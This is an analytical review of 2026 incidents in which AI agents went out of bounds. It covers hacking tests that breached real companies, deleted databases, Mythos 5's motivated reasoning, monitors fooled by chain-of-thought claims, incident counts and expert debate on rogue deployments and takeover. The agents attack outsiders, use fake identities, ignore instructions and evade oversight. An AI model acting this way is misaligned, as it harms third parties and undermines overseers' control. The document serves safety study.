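| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise, supposedly offline | 15 systems installed a malicious package; a company's database entered | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | 30 July | Isolation, live monitoring |
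| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | As above | User data copied, records deleted | As above | 30 July | As above |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | As above | Third parties' systems entered | Anthropic, in August | About eight months | As above, plus a way to abort |
| OpenAI, Medicare | Research on medical spending | Non-public files read | OpenAI, by 12 August | 84 days to the agency | Live monitoring, limits on access |
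| Replit | Building an application | Live database deleted, then restored | The customer, almost at once | Days | A freeze that the software enforced |
| PocketOS | Routine work on test systems | Live database and backups deleted, then recovered | The customer, almost at once | Days | Approval for deletions, a narrower credential |
| Melbourne gym | Booking a class | One lost waitlist place | The user, from the agent's own message | Possibly months | Approval, a way to undo |

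In nearly every case in the table, people had given the agent more access than its task required. AISI's agents needed to download tools but had access to the whole internet. The PocketOS agent needed a test environment but found a credential for the live one. Unsecured credentials also helped the agents at Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test. But better management of credentials would not have prevented every case, because OpenAI's agent needed no account or password to enter the Medicare portal, and the gym's software never checked who was cancelling a booking.

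How quickly people detected the damage depended largely on who was harmed. Lemkin and Crane noticed at once because their own databases were gone. When the damage affected outsiders, the company running the agent had no such signal, and the victims did not know where to look. Those cases took from three days to about seven months to detect. This pattern is worrying because the outsiders never agreed to take the risk.

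Many of the agents also met an obstacle to their goal and found a way around it. The obstacles were AISI's faulty prompt, the health institute's refusal, the failed credential at PocketOS and the full gym class. The spreadsheet task that started OpenAI's trouble in May followed the same pattern. These cases do not show that agents usually respond this way, since an agent that stops at an obstacle rarely makes the news. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds.

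### Did the agents know they had gone too far?

The cases differ most on this point. Many of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of bounds but continued with it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Crane questioned the PocketOS agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only test data. Because such an answer is not a memory of the decision, it may be only a plausible story.

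Mythos 5 is the hardest case. In Anthropic's test, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to have believed that their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements as evidence of their beliefs.

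Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received from the systems it was attacking, without the surrounding context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

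AISI tested the same question on its own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would do harm.

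After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 edits. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three samples concerning, but the other 22 are just as informative. In those, an explicit prohibition worked where 16 pieces of evidence about real people had not. AISI's original prompt contained no such prohibition. Clear instructions therefore look like an easy and useful precaution, but they failed 12% of the time, so they could not be the only one. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face used unapproved routes despite instructions not to, and the Replit agent also disregarded its instructions.

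The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise because the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file wasn't evidence for this. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than weaker Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found much the same in its own incidents and calls it "biased reasoning".

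Errors that all point in one direction are good evidence of a bias towards finishing the task, but weaker evidence that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of such knowledge and found only weak indications that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The model's claims about whether the targets were real therefore resemble wishful thinking more than lying. The fake identities were still deception, whatever the model believed about the maintainer.

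Nor is Mythos 5 alone. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on seven models, six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
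| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models do far better, which might mean its training has improved. But they also raise the possibility of an alignment test much more often, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, since the model held back mostly because of practical barriers rather than moral objections. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be poor evidence of how it would treat real people. The figure for Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss, because the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's own replication also found large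 differences between models: Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Live monitors that block dangerous actions reliably caught this sort of behaviour. The newer offline monitors, which read a model's chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. OpenAI's new monitors also read chains of thought, so they could have the same weakness.

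## What counts of incidents can and cannot show

Single cases show that agents can get out of control, but not how often they do. Several organisations have tried to count such cases, and by the autumn of 2026 their totals ranged from 19 to 698. The totals differ mainly because the organisations counted different things. None of the organisations gives the number of tasks that agents carried out over the same period, so nobody can calculate a rate from these totals.

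### Who counted what

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For the report, METR compiled incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, now has 44 entries: 18 from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously.

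METR chose the 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests, keeping the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta, which probably reflects what the companies publish rather than how their agents behave.

METR graded each of the 44 incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 incidents the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This reasoning is partly circular, because an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would probably not have made the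 list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

The main conclusion of the exercise, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That conclusion also draws on tests of unreleased models and on confidential information from the companies, so it does not depend on the count being 44 incidents rather than 30 or 60. METR thinks keeping such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

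OpenAI keeps its own list of incidents and decides what goes on it. The list had reached 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's reporting framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News).

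Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, the earliest in January and the latest on 6 October. The drop after June may only reflect how long OpenAI takes to find cases. The four most recently added entries all date from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them in August or September. At that pace, many cases from September would still be undiscovered in mid-October. But OpenAI says it has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which could have caused a real fall.

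The largest total of incidents comes from users' own posts. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to deceive people or act against their wishes. Their search returned 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale. Of those, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

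Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend, but the 698 incidents are only "scheming-related", a label that also covers open disobedience. Three quarters of them received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour. Only one incident, in which an agent publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and the researchers relied mostly on the language model to screen out implausible ones. In a trial on 52 posts, the model's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers matched each other. This is encouraging evidence that the model reads posts as an expert would, but the trial did not test whether the posts were true.

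Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover harm from every kind of AI, so their totals are not counts of agent incidents. They also draw heavily on news reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026, but some of the events happened outside those months. A chart of new entries by month would therefore partly reflect the editors' pace of work.

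### The agents that "went rogue" at over half of UK firms

Businesses that sell software for managing agents also publish figures, which tend to be much more dramatic. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported on a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries, carried out for the software company Dataiku. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 53% of the British CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

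A yes could mean that an agent wiped a customer database, that an agent offered a customer a discount slightly above the permitted limit, or that an employee gave an agent access to a file it should not have had. A firm with one such event among thousands of agents counts the same as a firm whose only agent misbehaves every day. Respondents also may not always have known whether such an event had happened, since only 49% of the British CIOs could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done.

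If Harris spread its sample evenly across the eight countries, about 86 of the CIOs were British, and the margin of error would be around ten percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 53% and 31%. But British firms might use more agents, watch them more closely or have stricter policies, none of which would make their agents more dangerous. The term "UK firms" may also be too broad. According to Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments*, an earlier Dataiku survey, from August 2025, covered only companies with revenue of at least about $1 billion. If the 2026 survey did the same, we can learn little from it about small businesses.

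Dataiku has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Agent Hub, which gives IT departments control over the agents their colleagues use (techtouchasia, *Dataiku*, 2025). That interest may have influenced which questions Harris asked and which answers Dataiku publicised, though it doesn't make the figure false.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on the question. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). ServiceNow, another software vendor, found that 88% of UK firms had had an "agentic security incident" in the past year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*). That is higher than the 53% of British firms in the Dataiku story a month earlier because the two companies asked about different things, not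 because problems had become more common.

### Three times the incidents, five times the use

Suppose that reported incidents triple in a year. Whether agents have become more dangerous depends on how much more people use them, and on what share of incidents anyone reports. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 5 million | 5 times |
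| Reported incidents | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 100 | 60 | Down 40% |
| **If the share reported falls from 50% to 25%** | | | |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 1,200 | 6 times |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 200 | 240 | Up 20% |
| **If the share reported rises from 25% to 50%** | | | |
| Actual incidents | 400 | 600 | 1.5 times |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 400 | 120 | Down 70% |

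The actual rate of incidents per task is the number of reported incidents divided by the share of incidents that are reported and by the number of tasks. With these figures, agents have become safer per task if the share reported stays constant, and much safer if it doubles. The rate is unchanged if the share falls by 40%, and agents have become more dangerous if it halves. Newspapers would report the same tripling in every case.

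Harm can also increase while the rate of incidents falls. Even in the most favourable version of the example, the second year has 200 more incidents than the first. Someone deciding whether to use an agent should care about the rate, but a government, or a stranger whose booking an agent might cancel, has good reason to care about the total. Neither figure measures severity. A break-in at a hospital is worse than 300 misfiled emails, but it counts as only one incident.

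The count from X has the same problem. It grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were just talking about AI more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this growth with that of all posts that passed their first filter, which grew by a factor of 1.7, and of negative posts about AI, which grew by a factor of 1.3. This is good evidence that more talk about AI does not fully explain the increase. However, neither comparison measures how much people used agents. If use by people who post on X also grew about fivefold in those months, the rate of incidents per use did not change. The researchers accept that more use, a greater tendency to misbehave, or more attention to well-documented cases could each have contributed.

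When investigators do know the denominator, it usually covers a specific kind of activity. Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic found only four serious incidents in its 481 million transcripts. The figures are compatible because AISI was running hacking exercises and Anthropic was searching mostly uneventful records. Neither measures the risk to a customer of letting an agent file expense claims.

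### Errors in both directions

Companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. In September 2026, researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar incidents may be sensible in a list meant to illustrate different kinds of failure, but such a list cannot be used to measure frequency, because a count has to include repeats. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported outside data showing that the agents' activity had been more widespread than OpenAI had described.

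Disclosure can also make a developer look worse. OpenAI published six cases on 16 September because it had adopted a new policy, not because of a sudden rise in misbehaviour by its agents. A company that searches its old records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than a competitor that never looks, so ranking developers by their published incidents penalises those that are more open.

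News coverage introduces a different bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news reports favour events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful. Such databases miss most minor incidents, so they undercount incidents and make the typical one look more serious than it is. An agent deleting a company's database probably won't be news the fiftieth time, so a count based on news could fall while incidents become more common. Posts on X have the same bias to a lesser degree, because people share what they find striking.

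It is also unclear what counts as one incident. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry that covers several escapes and breaches at two companies. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is also a single entry, and it covers all of the nearly 700 cases in the study of posts on X. Counting only OECD entries reduces those cases to one, and adding the OECD's total to the study's total counts them twice. The attack on Hugging Face could reasonably be counted as one incident, about 700 (one for each agent that took part) or several thousand (one for each unauthorised action).

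Undetected cases lower every count, and the agents that hide their actions best are the most likely to be missing. This especially affects a count of scheming based on users' posts, because users have to notice the deception before they can post about it. False alarms inflate counts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, so a flag only means that someone should review what the agent did. Better monitoring will usually increase the number of known incidents while making agents safer to use.

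Some of these problems result from the design of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design choices, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Changing any of these could greatly increase the number of recorded incidents even if agents behaved no differently.

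### Grading the experiments

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of published experiments instead of counting incidents. They identified eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, and examined 19 studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. Each assessment involved three tests:

- *Construct validity* is whether the experiment measures what it claims to measure. A model that recognises a test question may just have memorised it, which is different from understanding that it is being tested.
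- *Content validity* is whether the experiment covers the whole property. An AI system that copies its files to another server has managed only part of what it needs to replicate itself in the wild.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment, for other models and in realistic conditions.

Three authors independently rated each study on each test as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating stood. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Two or more ratings of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Any other combination of ratings made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

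Lynch and colleagues tested whether 16 major models would resist being shut down. Many did, but in the scenario a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. The raters chose "caution" on all three tests, so the result counted as weakly plausible evidence of self-preservation.

The review then combined the assessments for each property, and checked how the verdicts would change if the raters had been stricter or more generous:

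| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Strict to generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that happened to work in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
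| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

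Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". In their framework, plausibility describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They warn that the verdict reflects how immature evaluation science is and does not show that the risk is low. Most of the experiments found the worrying behaviour, but under conditions too artificial to establish whether it would occur in real use, and no study was rated "reasonable" for external validity.

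The verdict is also less informative than the elaborate procedure suggests. Almost 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", and the rules label any study with three "caution" ratings and a positive finding "weakly plausible", so that label is close to a default for a mediocre study that found something. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, though nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The choice of studies was also subjective and favoured influential work, which probably over-represents striking positive results, though the paper points out that even this selection produced only weak evidence.

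The review's age is a bigger problem. The authors stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year, so the review includes none of the 2026 incidents. Its conclusion about situational awareness is the most outdated. That conclusion rests largely on an experiment by Phuong and colleagues, the only one of the 25 assessments to receive a "highly" rating of either kind, in which 2025 models failed tests of the ability. A year later, GPT-6 Astra recognized AISI's simulations as simulations in most of its runs.

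More realistic experiments would help, and so would studying how people use these systems. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. But Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly obtain strong evidence about the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would mean letting a model try to spread across the real internet. OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a realistic test of reward hacking when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but without the controls needed to isolate the cause.

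## What experts conclude, and where they disagree

Individual incidents and incident counts cannot establish how dangerous AI agents are, so much of the public argument relies on expert judgement. The experts who commented on the 2026 incidents mostly agree on the facts. Some see the incidents as a warning about far more capable systems, while others blame poor security and management. Others think it is wrong to call the agents rogue, because the software did what people had optimised and permitted it to do.

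### More than halfway to what?

Nate Soares directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that Soares called the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call" and predicted more autonomous cyberattacks if AI development continues on its current course. Both extrapolate from current agents, which already break out of bounds to finish a task, to the next models, which they expect to be better at it.

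Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack for METR, wrote two days after the METR report came out that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes a later version, in which Cotra added that such a takeover would start with the AI company itself.

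Cotra's figure is an estimate of how far agents' behaviour had moved along a scale, not a 50% chance of takeover. At one end is the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. At the other end, agents control the company that made them and, through it, much else. Cotra placed the attack past the midpoint because of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their goals were, and how much they deceived.

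Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. They could then bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gain influence as the company handed them more of its work. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Earlier in 2026, METR judged that agents could plausibly start such a deployment but were far from able to keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

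Cotra has read more of the agents' transcripts than almost anyone outside OpenAI, so the estimate deserves attention. But the scale has no units, and another investigator could reasonably put the midpoint elsewhere. The scale also mainly measures what agents try to do. Staying hidden from people who are looking for them may be much harder than anything the agents did in July, in which case the second half of the scale would be longer than the first.

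One objection to treating the Hugging Face incident as a warning is that it did little damage, and the economist Tyler Cowen made an argument of this kind. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that nobody should expect a mild hurricane because its first cloud brings only light rain. This is a good answer if the danger is growing. AI agents are well documented to be getting more capable, but it is less clear that they are behaving worse. In the British AI Security Institute's simulations, Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did, although they also suspected more often that they were being tested. The case for treating the incident as a warning is therefore stronger for what future agents will be able to do than for what they will be inclined to do.

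### The basics

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". On this view, talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the product look unstoppable and the company look less responsible. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, also finds nothing fundamentally surprising in the attack and concludes that OpenAI is becoming reckless.

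Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains what better engineering would involve. A prompt can tell a model to stay inside a boundary, but only something outside the model, such as a network rule, can enforce it. Dubach recommends four controls:

- Give agents short-lived credentials and narrow network routes.
- Record everything they do on one clock.
- Stop the run when it crosses a boundary, even if the behaviour is scientifically interesting.
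- Have a tested way to contact any outsider who is affected.

OpenAI's record supports much of this. Its staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, and the company later reported the Medicare breach to an inbox meant for tips from the public. "Perfectly" is probably too strong, because the agents got online through a flaw the maker of the package service did not know about. Still, OpenAI could have cut that service off from the internet.

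The best reply is that the models matter too. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the industry had run similar ones for years. He said models had since become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. The British simulations also count against a purely engineering explanation, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most runs and Opus 5.5 in none. A better sandbox would have contained both models but would not explain why they behaved differently.

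People who see the incidents as accidents also disagree about whether anyone can prevent the next one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that complex systems will sometimes fail even under flawless management. The essay compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, officials announced a national response team, which began with four part-time workers. A global network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The essay recommends starting to build the equivalent for AI agents now and being wary of banning whole categories of experiment.

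The essay acknowledges that Perrow himself thought society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. Learning from accidents is a sound policy as long as people survive them and can find out what happened. Soares's central claim is that people will one day fail to survive an accident involving sufficiently capable AI.

### "Exactly what it was told"

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, described the breach as "a model doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, similarly said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that people had designed a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route.

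Eryk Salvaggio gives the fullest version of this argument in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Almost all of the "1,200 agents" on the message board were copies of one model. Developers had trained it by rewarding text that leads to answers a computer can check, which favours words like "perhaps" that keep the search going. One agent wrote that perhaps the answer was online, and the next steps followed from that note. Salvaggio argues that engineers should expect a model optimised to find weaknesses to find them, and that explaining this behaviour doesn't require an emerging mind. Salvaggio still considers the behaviour worth worrying about, partly because a thousand copies can all make the same mistake.

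Moussouris's word "told" doesn't quite fit the facts, because OpenAI's instructions had ruled out the route the agents took. "Optimised" fits better, since OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. But a gap between what developers ask for and what their training produces is close to the definition of misalignment, so this account largely describes misalignment, even though it seems to be an argument against that explanation.

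In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that nobody should be reassured to learn that OpenAI's agents did not "go rogue" if the term excludes a machine like the paperclip maximiser. In this well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and people die even though the machine never acquires a sinister goal of its own.

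Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare agents to genies, which grant a wish literally and ruin the person who made it. They propose a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what people say and what they mean, and they expect agents to improve once developers compete on it. The comparison fits the Melbourne gym case well but the Hugging Face case less well. METR's report, published a month after their essay, showed that many of the Hugging Face agents understood that the attack was out of bounds, so a better grasp of what people mean would not have been enough to prevent it.

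The argument over words became heated when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "civilizations". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini replied that such language hides the real cause, which is that competing companies have little incentive to slow down for security. Patel answered that the behaviour makes no sense without words like motivation and collaboration. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that human-like terms are useful in practice because they help people predict what agents will do.

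It is fair to judge the descriptions of the agents as copies and as colleagues by how well they predict behavior, and each accounts for part of what the agents did. Thinking of them as copies explains why nearly all the established users of the message board joined the attack. It is easier to anticipate that they would hand out assignments and sign their messages if we think of them as colleagues. Neither description settles who was responsible, though OpenAI remains responsible for its test under both.

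### Three questions underneath

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents' behavior in tests predicts their behavior in use. Dubach points out that one unusual evaluation with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way. This is a strong point about the risk to customers, and OpenAI's own experiments found far fewer dangerous actions under the conditions of its commercial products. Dubach's point is a weaker reply to Cotra, whose scenario takes place inside an AI company, where agents often run without those protections. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal agent of this kind, and it was not in a hacking test at the time.

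Experts also disagree about whether containment can keep up as AI agents become more capable. OpenAI has promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring. Soares doubts that security measures can keep working once machines start to improve themselves. The incidents cannot settle this disagreement, because the agents escaped from poorly sealed environments and Soares is talking about systems that do not exist yet. A company can seal off an agent during evaluation, but doing so in everyday use would prevent tasks such as booking flights, which require a connection to the airline.

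An agent's intent makes no difference to the owner of a hacked server, but it may matter a great deal to people trying to prevent the next attack. If the agent misunderstood its situation, better information should stop it. In the British simulations, such information did not stop Mythos 5, but an explicit prohibition usually did. Researchers can run experiments like that without deciding whether an AI has intentions.

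### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they cited no incident.

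akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), and nearly 1,400 by the end of the month, according to Platformer. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

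Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough calculation of how much of each company had signed by the evening of 28 July, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The 96% of staff who did not sign the letter did not necessarily disagree with it. Some had not heard of it, some never sign letters, and some probably worried about their careers. The signatories included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. A petition can show that a view exists and that senior people are willing to hold it in public, but not how common it is, because people choose whether to sign and nobody records the views of those who don't.

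The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

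Soares criticised the letter's wording as too soft. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, can mean either that agents hack other companies or that machines replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks this was deliberate, because it let more people sign. As a result, the number of signatories doesn't show how many of them fear that machines will replace humanity.

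Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also have their own interests. Some investors called the talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, in which leading companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and colleagues that when OpenAI describes its models as dangerous, investors hear that they are powerful. A real slowdown would cost these companies money, which makes their support more credible, but the letter didn't commit them to anything. There is much less reason to suspect that OpenAI invented the attack as a publicity stunt, an idea Haggstrom also rejects, because Hugging Face had found the intruder and gone to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

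### What happens when someone asks the researchers

A survey can measure expert opinion better than a petition if it asks a defined group and most of the group answers. The main recent surveys of experts all closed before the Hugging Face attack became public, so they record what experts thought beforehand.

University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said AI had more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse. When an open question asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI, according to Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* adds that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

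This result is compatible with an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation. An open question about the greatest worry doesn't record lesser worries, and a question about extinction makes people consider an outcome they might never have raised themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey, but he declined because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

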